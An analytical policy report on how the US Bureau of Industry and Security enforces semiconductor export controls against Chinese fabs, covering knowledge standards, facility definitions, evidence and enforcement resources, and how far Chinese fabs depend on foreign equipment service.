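"Knowledge" in the EAR includes variants such as "reason to know". The term "encompasses more than positive knowledge", according to a footnote in Chan Robles' *Title 15*, an older copy of the regulations. Being aware that something is highly probable counts as knowledge, and BIS can infer that awareness from evidence that someone consciously disregarded facts or avoided learning them. A supplier that carelessly missed a clue has a better defence than one that saw it and ignored it.

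The table shows what BIS must prove about a person's knowledge to impose a civil fine. A criminal case also requires proof beyond reasonable doubt that the person acted wilfully.

| Conduct | What the person must have known |
|---|---|
| Sending any item subject to the EAR to an advanced-node fab | That the item was for making chips in a building that makes advanced-node chips |
| Sending chip-specific items to a fab whose output is unknown | That the item was for making chips in a building that makes chips |
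| Sending an item subject to the EAR to SMIC without a licence | Nothing about its use |
| Making a shipment that an is-informed letter restricts | Nothing about its use, once the letter has arrived |
| Using or servicing a machine under General Prohibition Ten | That a violation connected with the machine had occurred or was going to occur |

Under guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), a supplier may rely on what a customer says, with no general duty to "go behind" it, unless there is a warning sign, or "red flag". If there is one, the supplier must ask questions and reconsider the sale. If the answers don't resolve the doubt, it should drop the sale or put the facts to BIS, for instance in a licence application.

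BIS's red flags for fabs include a customer whose website advertised advanced-node production before October 2022, and one that says it makes only older chips but orders items that fabs use mainly for advanced ones. BIS also lists customers that decline routine installation, training or maintenance. That sign has become somewhat less useful in China, because a fab that expects BIS to refuse its supplier a licence has an innocent reason not to ask for service.

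A red flag makes it harder for the supplier to claim later that it had no reason to suspect a fab of making restricted chips, but it doesn't prove that the fab makes them.

### When a supplier doesn't know what the fab makes

In October 2022 BIS wrote that the licence requirements applied to US persons even if they did not know whether a facility made restricted chips. Under the narrower current text of section 744.6, as published in the eCFR in August 2026, licence requirements "may apply" in this situation, and only for foreign items in the chip-specific categories. BIS announced no change on this point in its summary of the November 2026 rule.

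The US person must still know that the item will be used to make chips. An American service company therefore needs a licence to repair a foreign-made etcher in a Chinese-owned fab if it can't find out what the fab makes, but this provision doesn't require one to repair an ordinary foreign water pump there.

BIS has to prove only that the supplier knew the fab made chips. The supplier's best defence is that it knew what the fab made, and that the fab made only older chips.

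Read literally, the rule applies even to a supplier that the fab has deceived. Suppose a fab signs a statement that it makes only 28-nanometre chips, and is later found to have made 14-nanometre chips as well. A supplier that believed the statement did not "know" what the fab made, so the rule applies. This reading would punish even a supplier that had investigated thoroughly, and it fits badly with BIS's guidance that suppliers may rely on customers when there are no red flags.

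Section 744.6 lists customers' statements, public information, the capability of the item and proprietary market data among the things a US person should review. A supplier that reviewed none of these would struggle to show that it knew anything about the fab.

### One building or two

The EAR define a facility as "a building or outdoor area" where people use an item for a particular purpose. So one restricted production line makes its whole building restricted, but not the other buildings on the campus.

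Suppose a Chinese company that is not on the Entity List makes 14-nanometre chips in Building A and 28-nanometre chips with flat transistors in Building B. Only the 14-nanometre chips are advanced-node. A Californian supplier receives two orders for Building B, one for an EAR99 seal and one for an etcher module in a chip-specific category. The table covers only the advanced-node control in section 744.23.

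| What the supplier knows about Building B | Seal | Etcher module |
|---|---|---|
| It is separate and makes only 28 nm chips | No licence needed | No licence needed |
| It is separate and makes chips of an unknown type | No licence needed | Licence needed |
| It also contains a 14 nm line | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| A bridge connects it to Building A | Licence needed unless BIS has cleared the building | Licence needed unless BIS has cleared the building |

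The last row comes from a red flag in guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). If a bridge, tunnel or other connection joins an older fab to an advanced one, BIS treats the two as a single facility. The supplier or the fab can overcome this only with an advisory opinion from BIS confirming that the older building doesn't make advanced-node chips.

This rule makes sense because chip companies use enclosed bridges to carry wafers between buildings and can split one production process across them. But its legal basis is uncertain. The guidance opens with a disclaimer that it "does not change or interpret the EAR", and the definition in the regulations refers to "a building". A supplier could argue that a staff walkway doesn't turn two buildings into one. BIS would probably do better to argue that the connection gave the supplier reason to suspect its part would end up in the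 other building.

In December 2023 BIS confirmed that a facility can include a research fab that doesn't manufacture in volume. But when asked about one that made only prototypes and could not mass-produce chips, BIS gave no ruling and suggested that the company request an advisory opinion. So it is unclear whether a pilot line for 7-nanometre chips makes its building restricted before commercial production starts.

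The building rule saves BIS from tracing individual wafers. To bring a case over the seal, BIS would need to show that Building B contained an advanced line, that the supplier knew this when it shipped the seal, and that the seal was for making chips there. A shared storeroom makes this harder to prove, because a part that arrives for Building B can easily end up in Building A. BIS doesn't specify how suppliers should track a part after delivery.

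### Where evidence could come from

Machine data and service records are probably the best evidence outside the fab. A toolmaker's engineers may see error logs, wafer counts, alignment measurements and some process settings. A scanner that repeatedly exposes the same layer with very tight alignment may be making advanced logic chips, but some permitted memory chips also need repeated patterning. Fabs guard their process settings, and a log may identify a product only by a code.

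BIS can subpoena records that an American toolmaker holds in the United States. Records in China are harder to get because China's 2021 Data Security Law bars organisations there from giving locally stored data to foreign law enforcement without official approval.

A parts order can reveal a machine's model, its location and how heavily the fab uses it. BIS already lists a similar warning sign for military equipment: an order for enough parts to service a hundred machines in a country that has two. But an order for seals or valves doesn't show which chips a fab makes, because those parts wear out in either case, and a distributor's order may not name the building where the parts will be used.

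TechInsights' teardown of the Mate 60 Pro processor was strong evidence that SMIC could make 7-nanometre chips, but a teardown can't show which building or etcher a chip came from. That matters less in a case over delivering the chip to Huawei, since one covered American machine anywhere on the line is enough. In a case over a machine switched to a different use, a teardown shows only that the company was using the process somewhere by a certain date.

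**Company correspondence and disclosures.** BIS built much of its account of Applied Materials' conduct from the company's internal messages, but it can't easily obtain SMIC's. GlobalFoundries and Exyte reported their own shipments, partly because suppliers that do so can hope for a smaller fine, whereas a Chinese fab has little to gain by reporting itself.

**Whistleblowers.** A process engineer inside the fab is one of the few people who could connect a machine's serial number with a product and a date. Disclosing this would be very risky, because China's counter-espionage law has expressly covered documents and data related to national security since 2023. Former employees living abroad and suppliers' staff are more likely witnesses, though their knowledge may be out of date.

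A witness who sees a new American part at SMIC can't tell whether it arrived illegally, because it may have been licensed. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025* states that the Biden administration granted more than 2,100 licences for companies on the Entity List, most of them for SMIC and Huawei. Unlike BIS, a visiting engineer can't check a part against the agency's licence files.

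### What suppliers can see

Toolmakers object that they have no power to audit their customers. They can't demand production records or walk through every building, and a fab that wants to deceive them can prepare for a visit. This objection is stronger for companies that don't deal with fabs directly, such as one that sells valves through a distributor.

A claim not to know what a machine is used for is less convincing from a company that maintains scanners. Its engineers work beside the production line, know which building each machine is in and may see a fab prepare equipment for a new process. BIS can attribute an employee's knowledge to the company, so if a field engineer in Shanghai learns of a 14-nanometre line, BIS may treat the whole company as knowing about it. If managers tell engineers not to ask about a fab's products, BIS would call that "self-blinding" and usually treat it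 as an aggravating factor.

Even so, an engineer doesn't see everything, because wafers travel through modern fabs in closed containers and the customer can limit access to other machines and to process data. The engineer may learn that the building has an advanced line but not whether this etcher serves it. Knowledge of the advanced line would usually be enough for a case against the supplier, but not for one against the fab over the etcher's change of use.

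Advice from BIS, including advisory opinions, may be getting harder to obtain. *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026) describes the Commerce Department as emphasising enforcement and engaging less with industry.

### Official checks in China

BIS also sends its own officers to foreign companies. In a post-shipment verification, they check that an exported item is where it should be and that the company is using it as intended. They can rate the result favourable, unfavourable, or "unverified" if they could not complete the check, perhaps because the company restricted access.

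End-use checks in China depend on the commerce ministry. A BIS official said that before October 2022 the Chinese government had not allowed one for over two years, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Has Completed Over 130 China End-Use Checks Since UVL Policy Change* (2024). BIS then announced that it could move a company to the Entity List if it could not complete a check within 60 days. Over the following year, it completed more than 130 checks in China. ArentFox Schiff's *US Drops New Export Controls on the Chinese Semiconductor, Advanced Computing* notes that a government's sustained lack of cooperation can be grounds for such a listing.

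The threat of being added to the Entity List clearly worked on companies that wanted to stay off it, but it can't pressure SMIC in the same way because SMIC is already listed.

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026) counted 642 post-shipment verifications that BIS approved for China and Hong Kong in fiscal years 2020 to 2024. The yearly number fell from 84 in 2020 to 62 in 2022, rose to 238 in 2023 and dropped to 174 in 2024, or about one for every 10,000 exports that year. The figures for 2021 and 2022 include Hong Kong and checks that BIS approved but never carried out, so they do not necessarily contradict the official's account of a standstill.

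The auditors found that 99 of the 642 checks were still open. BIS had never conducted 23 of them, which covered goods worth about $1.75 million in total. Those goods can't have included many large chipmaking tools, since a single new one can cost more than that total. In the other 76 cases, staff had missed the deadlines for closing the file. As a result, they failed to put Chinese parties on an internal watch list in 13 cases and to open preliminary investigations in five. Managers learned of the backlog from the audit, partly because the case system could not send reminders.

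BIS accepted the recommendations but disputed the finding that its enforcement in China was inadequate, saying that checks are only one part of enforcement. That is reasonable, and a small sample of checks can still be useful if BIS chooses it well. The failures in follow-up are harder to excuse, because BIS had already decided that these shipments were worth checking.

Even a completed check has limited value for an installed machine. An officer can confirm that an etcher is in Building B but can't tell by looking what it processed last month. Checks also start from export records, so an etcher that arrived without a licence in 2018 is unlikely to be chosen. For some licensed goods, the importer must obtain an end-user statement from China's commerce ministry, according to the International Trade Administration's *China Country Commercial Guide*. Machines that needed no licence would normally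 have no such statement to compare with their current use.

### Staff, money and time

BIS's enforcement unit had 299 positions and $122 million in fiscal 2026. In *FY27 BIS Budget*, Kessler (2026), the head of BIS, told Congress in July that the unit's resources were "spread too thin", with more cases and leads than officials could handle. He asked for $301 million and 669 positions for fiscal 2027. The number of enforcement officials stationed abroad would rise from 25 to 65. He also requested 38 positions for engineers and other specialists who make the technical assessments behind enforcement cases. These specialists would be particularly useful in disputes about what a machine was making.

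Congress had not clearly settled the amount by early December. The Senate committee's bill would give the whole bureau $414.2 million, according to Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*. Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026) reports Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's testimony that new agents would pay for themselves through fines. That may be true of cases against American and allied companies, but fines on Chinese fabs would bring in little.

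In fiscal 2025 BIS completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries. It also completed 53 administrative enforcement actions, and its investigations led to 65 criminal convictions. The annual report's enforcement summary gives no separate figure for checks in China. The totals cover goods ranging from firearms to aircraft parts, so only a fraction of this work can have concerned chip factories.

The five-year limit for civil cases usually applies to prosecutions too, so in December 2026 the government can generally charge violations dating back to December 2021. If an unlisted fab switched an etcher to making 7-nanometre chips in November 2022, and the switch was unlawful under the broad reading of the transfer rule, BIS would have until November 2027 to charge it. To charge later use of the etcher, BIS would still have to prove the original switch from increasingly old evidence.

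Delays inside BIS use up some of that time. Two of the checks the auditors reviewed had stayed open for four to five years.

Companies under investigation often agree to extend the deadline for bringing a case. Applied Materials presumably did, because its February 2026 settlement covered an attempted shipment from November 2020. A Chinese fab that isn't negotiating with BIS has no reason to agree. In April, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a bill that would allow ten years. The bill would therefore help most in cases against fabs, where evidence may surface only when an employee leaves or someone takes apart an old chip.

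## How far Chinese fabs depend on outside service

A servicing ban reduces chip output only if fabs can't keep their machines running without the companies that built them. Advanced Chinese fabs have run American etchers and deposition tools without the makers' engineers since October 2022, and their output has grown. ASML, however, has continued to service its scanners in China, so nobody knows how long they would run without that service. Unnamed experts have estimated that the scanners would stop within a year, but no published failure data supports the estimate.

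### What wears out and who can fix it

The plasma in an etcher cuts trenches into the wafer but also wears away the chamber, especially the ring around the wafer's edge. Technicians regularly open the chamber, replace the worn parts, clean it and process test wafers until the trenches come out right. A deposition tool coats its own walls along with the wafer, and once that coating is thick enough to flake, the particles ruin chips. Cleaning gas removes most of the coating, but technicians still have to strip the chamber occasionally.

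A fab's own staff can do most of this work if they have the parts. They are more likely to need the manufacturer when the fault is in the control software, or when one chamber gives slightly different results from its neighbour and the cause is unclear.

The most predictable replacement in a scanner is the laser's discharge chamber, where electricity makes a gas mixture emit ultraviolet light. The chamber lasts for tens of billions of pulses, very roughly a year or two of heavy use. *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, an article in the newsletter ChinaTalk, describes replacing an exhausted laser as a job for at least one ASML engineer, with Cymer or Japan's Gigaphoton supplying the new one.

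The wafer stages, the two tables that carry about 330 wafers an hour under the lens, are much harder to replace. A Chinese columnist quoted by Asia Times warned that removing a stage without factory calibration can destroy an alignment that field engineers can't easily restore.

| Machine | What wears or fails | Rough interval on a busy line | What the repair takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Etcher | Edge rings, chamber lining, seals | Weeks to months | Spare parts, cleaning, test wafers |
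| Deposition tool | Chamber lining, heater, gas plate | Weeks to months | Spare parts, cleaning, test wafers |
| Etcher or deposition tool | Pumps, valves, power generators | Irregular, often years | Replacement units, fault-finding |
| Scanner | Laser chamber and laser optics | About one to two years | Specialist parts, laser alignment |
| Scanner | Stages, sensors, lens elements | Irregular, often years | Maker's parts, software and calibration |

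These intervals are typical values and vary with what the fab makes. Toolmakers rarely publish failure rates, and Chinese fabs don't publish theirs. Service is also more continuous than these intervals imply, because ASML and Tokyo Electron station full-time staff at fabs to calibrate machines and change parts, according to ChinaTalk.

### After the American engineers left

American companies ended on-site and remote support at advanced Chinese fabs when the October 2022 rules took effect, McGuire (2025) told Congress in *Protecting the Foundation*. YMTC lost this support. In the same month, Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research also stopped sending it equipment for making NAND with 128 or more layers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chip Toolmakers Cut Off China's YMTC*.

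If a fab loses outside service, its existing lines should stop more often, or their yield (the share of chips that work) should fall. A fab that still gets service but can't get new machines can run its existing lines normally, but it struggles to expand or to start making a more advanced generation of chips.

Press reports in early 2023 described job cuts at YMTC and a delay to its second factory. These look more like effects of a shortage of new machines than of a shortage of service, though memory prices had also collapsed. Production continued, and industry estimates put YMTC's capacity at roughly 100,000 wafers a month in 2022 and 130,000 at the end of 2024. Its most advanced chip had 232 layers when the Americans left, and by early 2025 TechInsights had found one with 294. The Next Web's *The US wants to cut off China's chip equipment* reported in 2026 that YMTC was still expanding.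 YMTC doesn't publish its yield or downtime, so the withdrawal may have raised the cost of each chip without outsiders noticing.

American parts for SMIC had needed licences since 2020, so SMIC mainly lost engineers in the 2022 withdrawal. It later made the 7-nanometre processor for Huawei's Mate 60 Pro. The Next Web reports that SMIC was trying to double its 7-nanometre capacity in 2026 and had begun pilot runs at 5 nanometres.

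The best public evidence of a maintenance problem at SMIC is from early 2025. Something went wrong during annual maintenance, and newly installed machines performed worse than expected. Yields suffered for more than a month, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's premier chipmaker SMIC faces chip yield woes*. SMIC had forecast first-quarter revenue growth of 6% to 8%, but revenue grew by only 1.8%. It then fell by 1.7% in the second quarter and rose by 7.8% in the third.

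Tom's Hardware links the trouble to the American ban, because SMIC's engineers have no formal qualification to service the machines. The link is plausible but appears to be the outlet's own inference. The new machines caused part of the loss, and fabs with full manufacturer support also have accidents during maintenance. Even if the ban caused all of the loss, the damage was a few percent of revenue for about two quarters.

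The DRAM maker CXMT grew from about 70,000 wafers a month in 2022 to 200,000 by the end of 2024, according to industry estimates. It is the weakest of the three cases as evidence about service, because it isn't clear how much support it lost. CXMT was not on the Entity List, so American companies could still supply production that they judged to be below the DRAM limits.

All of these fabs still had some outside help. McGuire says that SMIC South, which has China's largest 7-nanometre line, kept receiving machines and maintenance from allied countries after losing all American technology. He also cites a congressional investigation into Chinese customers that American companies could not supply. It found that ASML's and Tokyo Electron's revenue from these customers more than tripled between 2022 and 2024, while their total revenue from China grew by only half. Fabs could often buy a Japanese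 etcher to replace an ageing American one.

American parts also kept arriving, some under licence and some without, as the penalties against Applied Materials and Coastal PVA show. The withdrawal is therefore good evidence that fabs can maintain American etchers and deposition tools with their own staff, allied suppliers and a restricted flow of parts, but it gives little indication of what would happen if the allied suppliers left too.

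### Where the one-year estimate comes from

In an August 2024 report on ASML's expiring Dutch service licences, Bloomberg made an early prediction that losing support could leave at least some of ASML's machines in China inoperable as soon as the following year. Bloomberg cited unnamed people familiar with the matter on the licensing plans but gave no source for the technical prediction.

*The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025), an article from the think tank CNAS, cites one unnamed manufacturing expert who said that ASML's machines need maintenance by the company about every six months. The article concludes that a service cutoff would "significantly degrade" China's immersion scanners in a year. The one-year figure seems to be CNAS's own inference. The American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (April 2026) repeats the six-month interval, citing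 only CNAS.

ChinaTalk published the strongest claim, also in 2026, reporting that "some experts" think all the advanced lithography and etching tools would be inoperable within a year. The article draws on interviews with people in government and the chip industry, so the claim may be independent of the earlier estimates. But the article names nobody and gives no failure rates, and it also argues that Chinese fabs would not stop suddenly.

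The prediction went from some machines failing, to the fleet getting worse, to every machine failing, though nobody published new data during that time. A six-month service interval doesn't support the claim that every machine will fail, because missing a service makes a breakdown more likely but not immediate.

"Inoperable" also doesn't distinguish between a scanner that has stopped and one that can no longer make advanced chips. A scanner whose alignment has drifted by a few nanometres may be useless for 7-nanometre chips, whose most critical layers need several precisely aligned exposures, but still good enough for 28-nanometre ones. Without outside service, many scanners could quite plausibly become unfit for advanced work within a year or two. That would achieve much of what supporters of a ban want, even if the machines kept running.

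McGuire told Congress, without giving a date, that China probably could not keep operating its deep ultraviolet scanners without ASML, and that with allied service it might maintain its 7-nanometre production for the foreseeable future. He therefore wants BIS to issue guidance on General Prohibition Ten stating that fabs with a Footnote 5 designation have probably acquired equipment illegally or are likely to make illegal chips, so anyone servicing or using their machines needs a licence. This would apply the reasoning of BIS's Ascend guidance to machines, but BIS would still have to prove a violation in each case.

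Some Chinese commentators also expect serious damage. One, quoted in Asia Times in April 2026, said equipment without its makers' support would suffer a "chronic death", while others thought the MATCH Act's effects would be short-lived. What is known about wear fits a slow decline better than a one-year deadline.

Bloomberg's prediction was never properly tested. The Dutch government may have refused some service licences, but McGuire said in November 2025 that allied companies still had staff on site at advanced Chinese fabs, including SMIC's.

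### Local engineers and substitute parts

Most of the people who service foreign machines in China would still be there after a servicing ban. ChinaTalk reports that ASML and Tokyo Electron hire their field engineers locally and that toolmakers often use subcontractors, which in China would be Chinese companies. ASML sends some specialists from the Netherlands for difficult jobs. If ASML had to withdraw, Chinese fabs could try to hire its local engineers at higher salaries to do much the same work.

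ASML's workforce in China grew from under 500 in 2017 to more than 1,600 in 2023, according to China Daily. The company lists 12 customer support sites and a training centre in mainland China. Liu's *ASML to Add 300 Staff in China This Year* (2026) reports that it planned to hire about 300 more people in 2026, including service and installation engineers. Some of the work does not require rare skills. According to Yicai's *ASML Is Hiring in China as Dutch Chip-Making Gear Maker Expands*, recruits with only a polytechnic diploma join the front-line maintenance team.

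Field engineers don't solve every problem alone. ASML's job advertisement for a *Field Application Engineer* describes the role as a bridge between customers and the company's product and research teams. An engineer who moved from ASML to SMIC would keep their practical skills but lose authorised access to the machine's diagnostic software and technical drawings, as well as the help of the colleagues who designed it. This would probably matter most for an unfamiliar fault, and much less for a routine laser change.

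Parts may be harder for Chinese fabs to replace than service staff. BNN Bloomberg (2023) reported that China had few domestic alternatives for repairing foreign equipment. The situation has improved since then, but unevenly. ChinaTalk says that unauthorised parts suppliers are common, some working from leaked designs, and that the Chinese company RSLaser might be able to replace a scanner's light source. Fabs can also stockpile parts before a ban or take them from machines they can spare. In *USMCA Enters Annual Review*, TrendForce expects fabs to use stockpiles and third parties, but says outside suppliers may struggle with software and precision components.

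For etching and deposition, a fab can also replace the whole machine. ChinaTalk judges Chinese tools to be at or near the level that advanced chips require, though they may be slower and their makers couldn't quickly replace a large foreign fleet. But in a UBS survey of customers, cited in 2024 by DIIS's *Export controls effectively constrain China's advance in microchip production*, 70% of respondents rated local equipment worse on stability, precision and reliability. The survey is at least two years old, and Chinese fabs have since had much more practice with domestic tools.

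Inspection and measuring machines could be a second weak point after lithography. Foreign companies dominate this market, and China Leadership Monitor describes the machines as critical to high yields. A fab with a faulty inspection machine can keep making wafers, but it may not discover a defect until the defect has ruined many of them.

### Why scanners are harder to replace

China has no comparable fallback for scanners. Ball (2025), in *Export Control Loopholes*, told Congress that Chinese companies use ASML's immersion machines to make every Huawei chip and all their high-bandwidth memory. The claim doesn't hold for all of Huawei's older stock, since some Ascend chips contain dies from TSMC, but it fairly describes advanced production inside China.

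Chinese companies have begun making immersion scanners, but very few. They planned to make about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, according to HotHardware's *China's New DUV Lithography Machines Mark A Major Shift*, whereas ASML shipped 131 in 2025. If China has 300 immersion scanners and a tenth of them fail in 2027, the planned Chinese output would not replace those 30, even if the new machines worked as well as the old ones.

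Chinese immersion scanners probably won't work as well as Dutch ones at first. UBS expects them to reach high-volume manufacturing in two to five years (The Next Web's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML's top tool this decade*). The leading Chinese model uses projection lenses from Zeiss, which says that it sells lithography optics only to ASML (The Next Web's *China's answer to ASML runs on Zeiss lenses, Financial Times reports*). A Chinese scanner that depends on Zeiss lenses may be as difficult to repair as a Dutch one.

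### What the upgraded scanners show

In December 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that advanced Chinese fabs had upgraded older ASML scanners without the company's help. According to Tom's Hardware's summary of the report (*Chinese fabs are reportedly upgrading older ASML DUV lithography chipmaking machines*), the fabs obtained stages, sensors, optical parts and control systems on secondary markets, including parts from machines dismantled outside China. Independent engineers, some of them former lithography specialists, installed and calibrated the parts. By August 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, fabs were using such engineers and parts to prepare for a servicing ban.

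This is the best evidence against CNAS's statement that only ASML can maintain its scanners, because fitting a better stage and realigning the machine is at least as hard as most repairs. If the report is right, the Chinese columnist's warning about removing stages is too pessimistic for the best independent teams.

The report doesn't show that those teams could maintain the whole fleet. It doesn't establish how many scanners they upgraded or how often they failed, and Fudzilla adds that it is unclear whether SMIC and Huawei both obtained the full set of upgrades. A fab can also schedule an upgrade and wait for parts, but a breakdown may stop a production line at once.

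Under the rules that Tom's Hardware describes, ASML could still do basic maintenance on these scanners but could improve them only within narrow limits. A fab whose upgrade went wrong might still get ASML's help with an ordinary fault elsewhere in the machine. A full ban would end that help and increase demand for a small group of independent specialists.

The upgrades may also have made some fabs more dependent on parts from abroad. If the replacement stages come from dismantled foreign scanners, the supply is limited and officials in other countries can try to stop it. A servicing ban that did not cover the trade in used parts would leave these fabs with an important source of support.

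### How many foreign machines are in China

The most reliable count of installed equipment covers only ASML. In November 2023 Shen Bo, the head of its China business, told TMTPost (2023) that almost 1,400 ASML machines were installed in China, including measuring equipment as well as scanners. A figure of 600 additional scanners for China, also reported that month, was a mistranslation of ASML's worldwide production target, as Tom's Hardware's *ASML to Install 600 DUV Chipmaking Tools in China by 2025* (2023) explains in a correction.

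Only some of the 1,400 machines matter for advanced chips. The American Enterprise Institute puts the number of immersion scanners in China at "several hundred". IO+'s figure of more than 300 deep ultraviolet scanners is similar if it leaves out dry models. Many of the immersion scanners are fairly new. McGuire says China bought 15 to 20 a year in 2021 and 2022, then 90 in 2024. Newer scanners should need fewer major repairs at first, which is another reason to doubt that the whole fleet would fail within a year.

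No similar count exists for American and Japanese machines, but the total must be in the thousands. The three largest American toolmakers sold more than $20 billion of equipment to China in 2024, according to McGuire. SMIC paid Applied Materials an average of about $8 million a machine before 2021. At that price, $20 billion would buy about 2,500 machines, including those for foreign-owned fabs and for fabs that make only older chips.

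Chinese companies have more immersion scanners than they need for 7-nanometre chips, so they could take parts and engineers from older production lines to keep the advanced ones running. If they did, a servicing ban might reduce output of car and appliance chips well before it reduced output of Huawei processors.

### What would settle the dispute

The most useful evidence would come from a fab that lost ASML's support but kept the same scanners. If the Dutch government has refused service licences for particular fabs, it could compare their output before and after the refusal, or let independent researchers do so. The comparison would need to follow the same group of scanners, because new machines could hide failures among the old ones in a fab's total output. It would need to run for at least 18 months and record the scanners' downtime, alignment errors and number of usable wafers produced.

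The timing of any decline in output would also help show what the fab lacked. If output fell within weeks, the fab probably lacked skills or software, whereas if it fell only after a year, the fab had more likely run out of parts. A single year without trouble would prove little, because Chinese fabs have had since 2022 to stockpile parts.

Evidence that a Chinese light source had run for months on an ASML scanner in normal production would weaken the case that Chinese fabs depend heavily on outside service, because they could then meet their most predictable replacement need domestically. The case would be stronger if fabs began dismantling working scanners for parts, or if prices for used stages and lenses rose sharply after a cutoff. Outsiders could learn some of this from customs records and equipment dealers.
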